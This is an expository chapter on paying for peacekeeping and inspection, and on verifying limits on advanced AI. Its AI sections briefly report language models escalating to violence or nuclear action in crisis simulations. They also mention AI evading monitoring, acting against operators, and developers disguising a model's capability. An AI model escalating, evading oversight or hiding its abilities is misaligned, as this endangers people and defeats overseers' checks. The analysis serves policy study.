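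The UN General Assembly divides the regular budget, which covers the UN's everyday work, broadly by capacity to pay. It starts from each country's national income, averaged over three and six years, and lowers the share of countries with heavy debts or low income per person. No country pays more than 22%. For peacekeeping, the Assembly gives poorer countries a further discount of up to 90% and adds the cost of these discounts to the bills of the Security Council's five permanent members, who can veto any mission. The shares below come from a UN bill for its force on the Golan Heights in January 2026.

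| | Regular budget | Peacekeeping |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 22.0% | 26.1% |
| China | 20.0% | 23.8% |
| Britain | 4.0% | 4.7% |
| France | 3.9% | 4.6% |
| Russia | 2.1% | 2.5% |

At the other end of the scale, the smallest and poorest members each pay 0.0001%, or about $5,100 of a $5.1 billion budget.

The United States is assessed a share of peacekeeping costs close to its share of the world economy, while China's assessment is well above its share, so it is hard to argue that the scale singles out the United States. But a 1994 American law caps the country's payments at 25% of the peacekeeping budget, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *How Much Does the U.S. Fund the United Nations?* On a $5.1 billion budget, the cap alone adds nearly $60 million a year to the country's unpaid dues.

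The duty to pay is also hard to enforce. Under Article 19 of the UN Charter, a country that falls two years behind on its dues loses its vote in the General Assembly. In the early 1960s the Soviet Union and France refused to pay for the UN's mission in the Congo. The International Court of Justice advised in 1962 that such costs were expenses of the UN, which members had to share. Yet when the Soviet Union faced losing its vote in 1964, the Assembly avoided formal votes for most of a session so that it would not have to decide whether to apply the rule. In 1965 the United States gave up trying to enforce it and reserved the same right to refuse payment. A permanent member that lost its vote in the Assembly would still keep its veto in the Security Council.

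### The cash crisis of 2025 and 2026

In mid-2025 the UN General Assembly approved $5.38 billion for peacekeeping in the year to June 2026, about 0.2% of world military spending. In October, UN officials said the United States would pay $682 million of its $1.4 billion in peacekeeping dues for 2025 (Bloomberg Government, *US Agrees to Pay Some But Not All of Its UN Peacekeeping*, 2025). But the Associated Press later reported that the Trump administration paid the UN nothing in 2025 (*US plans to pay $850 million of the $5 billion it owes*, carried by ABC News, 2026).

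The same month, Secretary-General António Guterres told every mission to cut its spending by 15%. Mishra reported in *Funding crisis forces deep cuts to UN peacekeeping missions* that this meant losing about a quarter of their personnel. Eugene Chen, a former UN official, explains the gap between the two figures in *The contingency plan for peacekeeping financing, explained* (2025). Troops and police account for about 46% of mission budgets, civilian staff for 26%, and running costs for 28%. Missions can't easily stop paying salaries or buying fuel, so most of the savings have to come from sending troops home. The order also came more than three months into the financial year, and a quarter fewer troops for the last eight months would save only 46% × 25% × 8/12, or just under 8% of the year's budget.

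The UN had previously coped with late payments by lending cash between missions, drawing on a reserve fund and reimbursing troop contributors later. Chen points out that these methods work only if the missing money eventually arrives, and this time the UN did not expect it to.

The NYU Center on International Cooperation's *UN Peace Operations Gone Broke* blames the two largest payers, the United States and China, for not paying in full and on time. The United States has done more damage, because the UN can postpone spending when dues are late but has to shrink its missions when they never arrive. China paid its 2025 regular dues in full on 29 October, about nine months late, according to Global Issues' *UN chief warns unpaid dues near $1.6 billion, as budget cuts deepen* (2025). It had paid its 2026 regular dues by September. The United States owed more than $2.3 billion of the $3.5 billion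 in peacekeeping dues unpaid at the end of April 2026.

A 75-year-old budget rule made the shortage worse. Suppose the UN has a budget of 100 and a country that owes 25 pays nothing, so the UN can spend only 75. The rule treated the missing 25 as unspent money and credited it against members' future bills, including 6.25 for the country that had paid nothing, so the UN collected less the next time.

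On 30 June 2026 the Assembly agreed to a four-year trial in which the UN will return unspent money only if it has the cash. In the United Nations' *Fifth Committee Approves Landmark Decision to Ease UN’s Chronic Liquidity Crisis*, the UN's controller, Chandramouli Ramanathan, said he had faced returning $1.5 billion within a year and now expected to return about $320 million. He said in Xinhua's *UN reform of budget rule is not a fix* (2026) that the real fix was for every member to pay in full.

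The Assembly also approved $5.1 billion for peacekeeping in 2026/27. The UN describes this as a 10% cut, although it is about 5% below the $5.38 billion approved a year earlier. Chen had warned against cutting budgets to match the money coming in, because the largest payer could then underpay the smaller budget too. If a country with a 26% share pays half its share every year, and the Assembly keeps lowering the budget to what it collected, the budget shrinks by 13% a year and halves in five years.

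*The UN Cut 2,900 Jobs* (2026) reports that the United States paid the UN $827 million in September 2026, only $102 million of it for peacekeeping, and still owed about $4.2 billion. The administration had told Congress that its peacekeeping money would go to operations in Haiti and the Democratic Republic of Congo. Choosing which missions to fund treats assessed contributions as voluntary. In August, Chen told Reuters that the United States would probably lose its General Assembly vote in January unless it paid more (KSL, *US plans $725 million payment towards its large UN debt*).

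The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) counted just under 79,000 people in UN and non-UN peace missions at the end of 2025. That was the lowest number in 25 years and 49% below 2016 (Sexton, 2026, *Peacekeeping missions at risk due to cuts, tensions*). The cash crisis can explain only the most recent part of this decline, because large missions such as the one in Mali had already closed.

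The United States disputes the size of its debt and says the UN is bloated. Withholding payment has given it leverage, and the UN cut jobs and budgets in 2026. A country also isn't free riding if it gets nothing from a mission. In the example, a state that valued the mission at 200 instead of 400 would lose 50 by paying its share. But the United States can veto the renewal of most missions. It demanded an end to the force in Lebanon, and the Council set that mission to close in December 2026. A permanent member probably sees some value in the missions it keeps voting to renew, and if it doesn't pay for those, it is free riding on the countries that do.

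### Who pays when nobody has to?

Economists had long expected the largest countries to pay more than their share. In a 1966 article on alliances, Mancur Olson and Richard Zeckhauser argued that the biggest member gains so much from a common defence that it will pay for much of it anyway, leaving smaller members little reason to add more. Hirofumi Shimizu and Todd Sandler looked for the same pattern in peacekeeping between 1994 and 2000. When they included missions outside the UN, they found signs that large, rich countries carried a disproportionate burden relative to their national incomes.

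Sandler and his co-authors use a "joint product" model to explain much of what countries do. In this model, a mission produces a public benefit for everyone and private benefits for those who contribute. A contributor might stop refugees from crossing its border, protect its trade or gain influence over the settlement. In the example, the largest state gets back 0.4 for each unit it spends, so it won't spend anything voluntarily. If each unit also brought it a private benefit of 0.7, it would get back 1.1 and would contribute voluntarily.

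Gaibulloev, Sandler and Shimizu tested this on spending from 1994 to 2006 and found that private benefits were the main influence on contributions to non-UN missions, where payment is voluntary, but mattered less for UN missions. This matches the model's prediction and suggests that assessments can get countries to pay for a peace that brings them no special advantage. But part of the result follows from the rules, since the UN bills each country based on its income, whether or not it cares about the war. The data also end long before 2025, when the largest payer stopped following those rules.

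### Why the troops come from poorer countries

None of these funding studies measures the whole burden, because the countries that pay most of the bills send few of the soldiers. Spill's summary of SIPRI's report lists the ten largest contributors of personnel as Uganda, Nepal, Bangladesh, India, Rwanda, Ethiopia, Burundi, Kenya, Pakistan and Indonesia. More than 4,400 UN peacekeepers have died since 1948.

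Part of the reason is that the UN reimburses governments at the same rate for every soldier, whatever the soldier earns at home. In 2025 the rate was $1,448 a month, or about $13.9 million a year for a battalion of 800. A government that pays its soldiers $500 a month can make money by sending them, while one that pays $4,000 loses money on each. Rich countries also became more reluctant to put their troops under UN command after the losses and failures in Somalia, Rwanda and Bosnia in the 1990s.

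Many poor countries send peacekeepers to gain training, prestige or a say in a nearby war, as well as money. The political scientists Katharina Coleman and Benjamin Nyblade found that the profit motive fits far fewer of these countries than people assume. Vincenzo Bove and Leandro Elia found that security concerns and a plentiful supply of soldiers help explain who contributes, which fits the joint product model about as well as Sandler's results do.

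When UN reimbursements run late, these countries bear costs that the payments were meant to cover. By May 2026 the UN was up to date in paying for troops but nine months behind in paying for the vehicles and other equipment that governments had supplied. It owed them about $483 million, according to the United Nations' *Amid Record High Arrears, UN Struggling to Survive as Organization*. Uruguay's delegate, speaking for a large group of developing countries, complained that the delay forced them to finance peacekeeping themselves. If governments borrowed the full amount at 8%, they would pay about $39 million a year in interest. Poorer countries that get a 90% discount on their assessments can therefore end up, in effect, lending money to the world's largest economy. Countries also lose reimbursement they had planned on when the UN sends their soldiers home early.

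### Paying for inspectors

Inspectorates cost much less than peacekeeping. The IAEA, which inspects nuclear sites, has a regular budget of a little over €400 million a year and spends roughly 40% of it on verification. Its members pay shares based on the UN's scale of assessments. For many years they held the budget nearly flat after inflation, even as the amount of nuclear material to inspect grew, so the agency has also relied on donations. When it began monitoring the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, it estimated the extra cost at €9.2 million a year and asked members for donations to help cover it.

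The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which carries out inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention, has a budget of about €80 million a year, which also comes mostly from assessed shares. But the convention requires a country that owns chemical weapons to pay for destroying them and, as a rule, for inspectors to check the destruction. This seems fair, and it keeps states that never had such weapons from paying for those that did. The rule works badly when the owner is poor or at war. The United States paid to destroy Albania's small stockpile, and donations from other countries covered much of the cost of removing Syria's in 2013 and 2014. As with the badly guarded nuclear stores described earlier, it was better for other countries to pay than to leave the weapons where they were.

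Even an inspectorate with a small budget can get caught in political fights. In 2018 Russia opposed an OPCW budget that included money for a team to identify who had used chemical weapons in Syria. Members approved the budget by 99 votes to 27. If contributions had been voluntary, Russia's opponents could still have paid for the team, but its findings would have been easier to dismiss as the views of those countries.

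### Coalitions of the willing

Some governments prefer to leave peacekeeping to countries that volunteer. A voluntary coalition can move faster than the UN, and its members usually have a stake in the result. In September 1999, Australian-led troops landed in East Timor five days after the Security Council authorised them. A coalition can also avoid a veto. When the Soviet Union opposed a UN force to monitor peace between Egypt and Israel, those two countries and the United States set up their own, the Multinational Force and Observers. It has been in the Sinai since 1982, and the three countries pay for most of it in roughly equal shares. Free riding is a small problem there because the states that gain most from the peace pay most of the cost.

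Outside states are rarely so willing to sponsor peacekeeping. Under the joint product model, voluntary missions go where contributors have something to gain, and may serve the contributors more than the peace. In June 1994 France, which had armed Rwanda's government, led a coalition into the country. Its soldiers saved some Tutsi, but many organisers of the genocide escaped through the zone they held. Sexton quotes SIPRI's warning that today's ad hoc missions are often "more militarized" and more open to the self-interest of the states involved.

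A mission that depends on donations can end up understaffed, as happened in Haiti. Kenya agreed to lead a police mission against the country's gangs, and the first officers arrived in June 2024. The plan was for 2,500 personnel, but donors gave too little, and only about 1,000 had arrived when the Security Council voted in September 2025 to replace the mission with a larger one. This time the Council added a UN office, funded through assessed contributions, to supply the force. The force still depends on voluntary contributions for its troops and their pay, and the office depends on the United States for about a quarter of its budget.

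## How far does advanced AI resemble the problems these tools were built for?

Governments developed arms control, hotlines and peacekeeping to deal with armies and weapons, which they own and outsiders can often see. Advanced AI is software, and private companies develop most of it and sell it to the public. Whether these tools suit AI depends on what cooperation would have to achieve and how AI differs from the weapons states have managed to limit.

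### What cooperation would have to supply

One aim is to reduce accidents and misreadings when armed forces use AI. They are adding it to weapons and to the software that advises commanders, and bad advice in a crisis could start a war that neither side wants. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes an experiment by Rivera and colleagues in which five language models, including GPT-4, acted as national decision-makers in simulated crises. All five tended to escalate, sometimes suddenly, and most of them occasionally took violent or nuclear action. Xu and colleagues later found similar behaviour in 12 newer models, and stronger reasoning did not prevent it. Developers have since replaced these models, and a simulation is weak evidence of what a military system would do. Still, a faulty system on either side could start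 a war, so for two rivals this kind of safety is a weakest-link good, limited by whichever side has the less safe system.

Cooperation would also have to reduce the pressure that racing puts on developers to cut safety. A developer that fears losing its lead may release a system before testing it properly. If "arming" in the arming game means skipping tests, each developer skips them whatever the other does. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) distinguishes this pressure from free riding on other developers' safety research, because competition undermines safety directly. Restraint is close to a weakest-link good among the front-runners, because if one rushes, the others come under pressure to do the same. A developer that is far behind can rush with little effect on the others.

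The remaining aim is protection from misuse, such as help with a biological weapon, and from loss of control, in which an AI system acts against its operators' wishes and they can't stop it. Here one careless developer can harm everybody. Suppose 19 of 20 developers each have a 0.1% chance of causing a catastrophe in a given year, and the other has a 10% chance. The total risk is about 11.7%. If the 19 careful developers eliminated their risk, the total would fall only to 10%. If the careless one became as careful as the others, it would fall to about 2%. The careful developers might therefore do best to give the careless one their safety tools, just as other countries might pay for locks on a poor country's nuclear stores.

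Finding a new safety method is a best-shot good. If one laboratory found a reliable way to detect when a model is deceiving its users, every developer could use it. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) warned that AI safety might be underfunded by default because it is a public good. It proposed an international Safety Project that would publish its safety findings but could license commercially valuable inventions cheaply to its members. The licences would be a club good, which would give countries a reason to help pay for the safety research.

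But a safety method protects people only if developers use it, and using it may slow them down and cost them money. A research project could fund the discovery, but getting every developer to adopt the method would need something more like a treaty. The discoverer may also hesitate to share a method that reveals how its models work, as nuclear states hesitated to share permissive action links.

Only some AI safety is a public good. A company gains from a chatbot that doesn't insult its customers, so it will pay for that safety itself. It has less reason to pay to protect people who will never be its customers. Gardels used the label without qualification in *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*, when writing about a meeting of Chinese and Western AI scientists in Venice. *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, 2025) treated the label as an open question,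 and drew on climate change, nuclear safety and global health to examine whether the idea helps.

### AI and nuclear weapons compared

| | Nuclear weapons | Advanced AI | Is AI easier or harder to control? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Civilian use | Mainly power and medicine | Most industries | Harder |
| Visibility | Large plants, silos and submarines | Large data centres, but invisible software | Harder |
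| Number of actors | Nine armed states | Few leading developers, many users | Depends on the aim |
| Ownership | Governments | Mostly private companies | Harder |
| Speed of change | Decades | Months | Harder |
| Copying | Each bomb needs new material | Almost free | Much harder |
| Scarce ingredient | Enriched uranium or plutonium | Advanced chips | Similar, for now |
| What rivals expect | Rough parity | Possibly a lasting monopoly | Harder, if they expect a monopoly |

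Civilian use matters because inspectors checking for banned work also see whatever else happens at a site. The same chips in a data centre may train a banned model, process a bank's records and analyse intelligence. Under the theory of dual-use technology, AI would therefore belong with cyber weapons and drones, on which states have almost no arms control agreements.

AI's visibility gives more reason for hope. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) places the clusters of chips that train leading models somewhere between missile silos and biotechnology. Like a silo, a cluster is large and fixed in place, and it needs a lot of power and cooling. But outsiders can't easily tell what a cluster is doing, just as they can't easily tell whether a fermenter is making beer, vaccines or germ weapons. To check that a training run stayed under an agreed limit, inspectors might ask how many chips a site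 has, how they are connected and what they are working on. The answers could also reveal how quickly a country can mobilise its computing power and which sites do secret work. Inspections of Saddam Hussein's palaces involved much the same trade-off between transparency and security.

Henry Kissinger and Graham Allison, whose 2023 comparison Fujimoto and Benz summarise, were less hopeful about finding anything to inspect. They stressed that AI is digital and its advances come from small laboratories and computing clusters, whereas nuclear weapons need extensive infrastructure. The more hopeful account seems to fit the training of a leading model, which takes thousands of chips, while theirs seems to fit running a copy or adapting it to a new purpose, which takes far fewer. Inspectors could therefore learn more about who is building the most capable models than about how people use them.

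The number of actors also depends on the aim. Kissinger and Allison regarded China as the only AI superpower besides the United States, so a deal to slow a race might begin with two governments. Daley adds that such a deal would need help from other states that host chips, cloud services and spare training capacity. Preventing misuse would involve many more countries, including any where someone could run a dangerous model. With each extra member, inspectors have more sites to visit, and more governments could learn from what the inspectors find.

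Private ownership of AI means inspections could expose commercial secrets as well as military ones. A government can order its officers to open a missile silo, but it would need laws to make companies admit inspectors. Those inspectors might work for a country where the companies have competitors. Daley notes that talks on inspections for the Biological Weapons Convention failed partly over commercial confidentiality. Inspectors under the Chemical Weapons Convention have visited thousands of commercial plants, so private ownership doesn't rule out inspections. But these inspectors look for particular chemicals, and can test a sample without learning much else about the business. Fujimoto and Benz point out that no comparable measurement can show in advance whether an AI system will cause harm.

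AI also changes faster than diplomats usually work. Scientists spent two decades developing and testing ideas for monitoring a complete ban on nuclear tests. Suppose that every year, better methods halve the computing power needed to train a model of a given ability. A limit of 100 units of computing power would, in three years, allow a model that needs 800 units today. To keep the limit meaningful, governments would have to revise it often, and developers might have to reveal their newest methods to show where to set it.

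Because AI models are easy to copy, inspectors have less time to catch a violation. Under New START, a side that discovered extra warheads could still respond before the other had built many more. A developer can copy a finished model in hours and hide the copies anywhere, and nobody can prove that the developer has deleted them all. Daley concludes that if a regime detects a forbidden model only after someone has trained and copied it, the information comes too late to serve as a warning. Inspectors would have to detect the violation during training, when the work is most secret.

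Scarce chips are the closest parallel to nuclear materials. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes most of the advanced chips, using lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML can supply. Counting chips as they leave the factory would reveal much less than looking inside a data centre, so the trade-off is mildest here. But businesses buy far more chips than enriched uranium, and a chip doesn't show what its owner uses it for. Controlling chips will also become less effective if developers learn to do more with fewer of them.

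### If the winner keeps its lead

Cold War arms control rested partly on each side accepting that it could not escape the other's retaliation. Daley warns that there may be no similar basis for restraint in AI if whoever gets ahead can stay ahead permanently.

In the arming game, a state that cheats gets 4 for one round and 1 in every later round, because its rival then arms too. Let w be the chance that one round of cheating instead gives it a permanent lead, so that it goes on getting 4. Restraint then pays only if

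d ≥ 1/[3(1 − w)],

where d is the discount factor. With no chance of a permanent lead, the minimum d is 1/3, as before. With an even chance it is 2/3, and once the chance reaches two-thirds, no government is patient enough to show restraint. If a permanent lead were worth 10 a round instead of 4, a chance of about 22% would be enough to rule out restraint.

A country that is behind in AI would also gain from a deal that gives it warning of its rival's progress, but a country that expects a permanent lead has little reason to provide that warning. A deal may be most likely when neither country can tell whether a lead would last.

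Nobody knows whether a lead in AI would last. The American nuclear monopoly ended after four years, although many officials had expected it to last longer. AI is easy to copy, which should help rivals catch up, but a system that speeds up its owner's research could extend the lead. Governments have to decide on a treaty before they know whether a lead would last, so their beliefs about this matter as much as the truth.

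### Is the nuclear analogy useful?

Fujimoto and Benz acknowledge the differences but choose nuclear arms control as their model. They argue that it dealt with dangers on a comparable scale, that it offers the longest record of hostile superpowers developing checks on each other, and that AI researchers already know its main ideas. They also see AI following a similar course to nuclear weapons. The United States tried to preserve its early nuclear lead, the Soviet Union caught up, and both built weapons that made crises more dangerous before they turned to arms control.

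Nuclear history is familiar, which makes it convenient for teaching the subject but is not evidence that the same methods will work for AI. The long record of arms control is more useful, though it mostly concerns weapons that states could check. If AI follows the nuclear sequence, serious agreements will come only after the leader has lost its advantage, which would be too late if the advantage were permanent. Fujimoto and Benz suggest that it may be too early for arms control limits on AI, and that governments could start with confidence-building measures.

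The analogy can mislead when people borrow nuclear strategy along with the inspections. One proposal that Fujimoto and Benz describe, Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, imitates mutual assured destruction, in which neither side can start a nuclear war without being destroyed in return. In the AI version, a state that tried to gain dominance would face sabotage by its rivals. Nuclear retaliation follows a visible attack, but sabotage would have to come before the project succeeded, on uncertain evidence of how close it was, so rivals could attack a project that was not a bid for dominance. The result could be closer to the game of distrust, in which a frightened general strikes first, than to stable deterrence.

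The analogy also leads governments to look for something to count, as they count warheads, but there is no agreed unit for what an AI system can do. Daley defends monitoring training compute for now, but warns that a model can gain new abilities without a new training run if it is given more computing power to answer questions.

Daley takes a position between the two sides, writing that the analogy is "methodological, not strategic". The methods that carry over ask what inspectors must see, what else they would learn, and whether they would find a violation early enough to matter. Rivals in AI can ask these questions without accepting parity.

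Nuclear history also shows how politics affects the amount of inspection governments demand. In early 1963 Nikita Khrushchev offered three on-site inspections a year to check a complete test ban, and Washington wanted seven. Each number reflected how much doubt a government was willing to accept, not a scientific calculation, and opponents of a ban could always point to some way of hiding a test. Daley expects similar arguments over AI, in which fear of spying leads governments to restrict access, critics use the remaining doubt to demand more access, and those demands increase the fear. Better AI could make this worse, because software that is good at spotting a forbidden training run will also be good at extracting secrets from the same data.

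This middle position seems the most convincing, but it doesn't meet the hardest condition, which is that both governments want a deal. Good methods can help governments that do, and Daley assumes this shared interest without trying to prove that it exists. The interest may also change over time. *The AI Risk Spectrum* warns that elections disrupt cooperation on AI, because new leaders may put competition first. Vaynman found that changes of leader made arms control agreements more likely. Both could be right, since one new leader can make a deal possible and the next can abandon it.

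### The talks on autonomous weapons

States have come closest to arms control for AI in their long negotiation over autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without further human intervention. Many of these weapons use much simpler software than the leading general-purpose models, but they raise some of the same problems. The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which has 128 parties and separate protocols for particular weapons. A group of government experts has led the work since 2017.

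Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin (2026), in *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security*, report growing support for a two-tier treaty. It would ban autonomous weapons that cannot be used in compliance with the laws of war and restrict all others. States still disagree about which weapons belong in which tier.

Much of the argument has been over definitions. China, Israel, Russia and the United States insisted on limiting the talks to "lethal" weapons. Most states objected that this could exempt weapons that injure people or destroy property. India, Japan and Singapore wanted to cover only weapons that identify, select and engage targets, because they feared a looser definition would include guided missiles. Most others thought selecting a target already includes identifying it. Bruun and colleagues think these technical disputes reflect a deeper disagreement over how many weapons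 a treaty should affect.

States also disagreed about human control. By 2025 most supported the phrase "context-appropriate human control and judgment". Austria, Pakistan and the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) argued that the laws of war already implicitly require such control. The United States called it useful guidance, but not an existing legal duty.

The experts adopted their final report by consensus on 4 September 2026, according to a UN transcript. In November the parties met in Geneva to decide what to do next. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed negotiating a binding protocol. Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reported that the campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states as supporting binding rules or open to negotiating them. In *US will say "no" to global ban on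 killer robots*, Edwards (2026) quoted the group's director as saying that only about a dozen states opposed a binding treaty, including the United States, Israel and Russia. The United States preferred voluntary norms, and Russia argued that existing law was enough.

*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the proposal became weaker. Løvold writes for Lex International, which campaigns for a treaty, and some of the account comes second-hand from closed meetings. The original plan was to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028. On Friday afternoon it became a "framework protocol", which nobody seemed able to explain. By about two on Saturday morning, the parties were considering a promise to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to "negotiate" and to "prohibitions and restrictions".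 By half past three, the text used "elaborate" instead of "negotiate" and no longer mentioned prohibitions and restrictions.

The conference ended on 21 November with a mandate for the experts to work out an instrument in 2027 and 2028. The parties will decide afterwards whether it should be binding. The Swiss ambassador who chaired the conference called this a "significant step forward". The ICRC (2026) regretted the failure to agree on "a clear and immediate negotiation mandate". Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, said the glass could be seen as half full or half empty, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). The half-empty view is easier to defend, since the states had already discussed the subject for more than a decade and did not commit to any limit.

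Under the consensus rule, the least willing state determines how strong the text is. The rule is only part of the explanation, because two of the countries most interested in developing these weapons did not want binding limits, and a majority vote would not have changed their position.

Verification would have been difficult as well. A software update might turn a remotely piloted drone into an autonomous one, so inspectors would need to see the code, which armed forces guard closely. Violations would also be harder to recognize than a gas attack, because people hit by a drone can't tell whether a person or a program chose the target. The talks never got far enough to test whether states could overcome these problems, so their failure is better evidence that states lacked political interest than that inspection couldn't work.

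Supporters of a treaty have other routes. Stop Killer Robots (2026) points out that a majority of the convention's parties, at least 65, can call a negotiating conference under Article 8. States could also move the talks to the UN General Assembly, which doesn't need consensus, or negotiate outside the UN, as they did for the ban on anti-personnel mines. Such a treaty could have stronger rules, but it might bind only the countries least likely to build the weapons. Russia, for example, never joined the mine ban.

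## How could limits on advanced AI be verified?

What inspectors need to see to verify a limit on advanced AI depends on what governments choose to limit.

| What the parties limit | Example | What inspectors would check | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | No model trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations | How many chips ran, how fast and for how long | Better methods get more out of each calculation |
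| Chip stocks | Owners must declare every large cluster | Where the chips are | A count doesn't show what the chips do |
| Measured capability | No model above an agreed score | Test results | A developer can make a model look weaker than it is |
| Particular uses | No wide release before tests for help with biological weapons | Which model is running, and whether it passed | Copies can run almost anywhere |

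Lawmakers have mostly used training compute to decide which models to regulate. The European Union's AI Act, for example, presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations poses a systemic risk. Caputo (2025) warned in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* that such rules assume models improve mainly through larger pretraining runs, in which a model learns to predict a huge body of text. Companies were already turning to other methods, such as letting a model reason for longer before it answers.

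### Perplexity as a speed limit

In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist (Pachocki, November 2026) proposed limiting the results of pretraining instead of its inputs. Pachocki recommended that developers compare their models by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Suppose a model gives the next three words of a passage probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. Their product is 1/64, the cube root of that is 1/4, and the perplexity is 1 divided by 1/4, or 4. On average, the model predicts these words as well as if it were choosing between four equally likely words each time. Better models have lower perplexity. Researchers usually report its logarithm, which they call pretraining loss.

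*OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes a passage saying that Pachocki expects "further transformative capabilities" when the logarithm reaches about 0.68 to 0.7. Developers would agree on a first limit, based on perplexity and other measurements, and promise not to cross it until understanding and monitoring of AI had improved by some concrete standard.

Eight days later Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, made a broader proposal in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They want limits on how far AI may exceed human ability. The limits could loosen as safety methods improve, but a developer would have to show its safeguards were adequate before passing each one. They argue that the rules must be shared so that cautious companies don't fall behind, and say that OpenAI paid a "real competitive cost"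 when it paused work on its most capable models in September. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, notes that Altman and Brockman don't say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

Limiting perplexity has one clear advantage over limiting compute, because better training methods loosen a compute limit but not a perplexity limit. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (thezvi, 2026) quotes a researcher at METR, a group that evaluates AI models, making a similar point.

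Jared Kaplan, chief science officer of OpenAI's rival Anthropic, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's loss figures and offered to work on shared measures, but listed three drawbacks of using loss as a limit.

The most serious problem with a limit on pretraining loss is that this measure doesn't reflect gains from reinforcement learning, the later stage in which developers reward a model for solving problems. Kaplan's figures appear in 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应* (2026), a Chinese news report. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss but scored 127 and 142.5 on a general index of ability. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137, against o3's 149, so a limit on loss would have stopped the weaker model first.

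OpenAI's own graph supports Kaplan. Thezvi points out that it shows little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years apart. A limit set just beyond GPT-4 in 2023 would have blocked GPT-4.5 but allowed most of the progress of those years. Pretraining has improved quickly again since GPT-5.3, so measuring it is still useful. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that OpenAI's measurement method may explain part of the graph's shape, and OpenAI admits that it tested the models on a small amount of text.

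Kaplan also objects that companies could change their training to make the loss look worse while the model stayed just as capable. They would have a reason to put more effort into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks is more likely to produce models that act against people's intentions. Anthropic has evidence that faulty reinforcement learning exercises contributed to some recent incidents. Kaplan would therefore also track a finished model's overall ability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, likewise wants AI's share of development work and progress in monitoring to get at least as much attention as the usual scores.

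Perplexity is also hard to compare between companies, because it is usually averaged per token, and models differ in how they divide text into these pieces. Suppose two models predict a 100-word passage equally well, with a total loss of 260. If one splits the passage into 130 tokens and the other into 180, their losses per token are 2.0 and 1.44. According to Davidmanheim, Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, so its models would look closer to any limit than they were. Measuring loss per character instead would remove this distortion.

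Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, think a third party could fairly easily build a shared test. They worry more that companies could build up a backlog of better training methods while a limit holds, which would let anyone who breaks the limit or steals the methods jump ahead quickly. They also think reinforcement learning alone may be enough to turn one of today's pretrained models into a superhuman AI researcher. They still favour the proposal, because a delay is worth having even if some of it is lost later, and companies could amend a flawed standard.

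The proposed remedy for gaming creates a problem between rival states, because auditors would read a company's training methods and data, and might train the model further to bring out hidden abilities. New START's inspectors could count covered warheads without learning how they worked, but there is no obvious way for auditors to check a training method without learning it. Perplexity therefore seems better suited to an agreement between companies that trust the same auditor than to a treaty between the United States and China.

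### From chips to training compute

Chips are much easier for a foreign inspector to count. To estimate training compute, the inspector multiplies four numbers:

training compute = chips × calculations per second × utilisation × seconds.

Utilisation is the share of a chip's top speed that it achieves in practice, since chips spend much of their time waiting for data. Suppose a data centre declares 20,000 chips, each capable of 10¹⁵ calculations a second, which is about the speed of Nvidia's H100, a chip released in 2022. They work on one model for 90 days, or 7,776,000 seconds, at 40% utilisation. The training compute is

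20,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 7,776,000 ≈ 6.2 × 10²⁵,

which is comfortably below a limit of 10²⁶. But the owner may have more chips than it declares.

| Share of chips undeclared | True number of chips | Training compute in 90 days | Within the limit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20,000 | 6.2 × 10²⁵ | Yes |
| 20% | 25,000 | 7.8 × 10²⁵ | Yes |
| 40% | 33,333 | 1.04 × 10²⁶ | No |
| 50% | 40,000 | 1.24 × 10²⁶ | No |

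The owner breaks the limit once it hides about 38% of its chips. It could also break the limit without hiding any, by running its declared chips for 145 days. So inspectors need to know what the chips are doing as well as how many there are.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes a method called compute accounting. A data centre's operator keeps a register of the work its chips do, and inspectors check it. The operator then shows that the unverified chip-hours are too few for a forbidden training run. In a year, 20,000 chips supply about 175 million chip-hours. A run of 10²⁶ calculations needs 69 million of them at 40% utilisation, so inspectors have to confirm how at least 60% of the total was used. That share rises if the data centre has more chips or the forbidden run needs fewer chip-hours.

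| Situation | Share of chip-hours that inspectors must confirm |
|---|---|
| One data centre, limit of 10²⁶ | 60% |
| The cheater reaches 60% utilisation | 74% |
| Better methods force governments to cut the limit to a quarter | 90% |
| Ten such data centres can share one run | 96% |

Inspectors could check the register without examining every job, by picking jobs at random and re-running parts of them to see whether the results match. Suppose a secret run takes up 40% of a site's computing time, disguised as ordinary jobs of equal size, and a re-run always exposes a false entry. Ten re-runs would then detect the secret run more than 99% of the time. If it were spread evenly over ten sites, it would take up only 4% of each site's time, but ten re-runs at each site, 100 in all, would still detect it 98% of the time.

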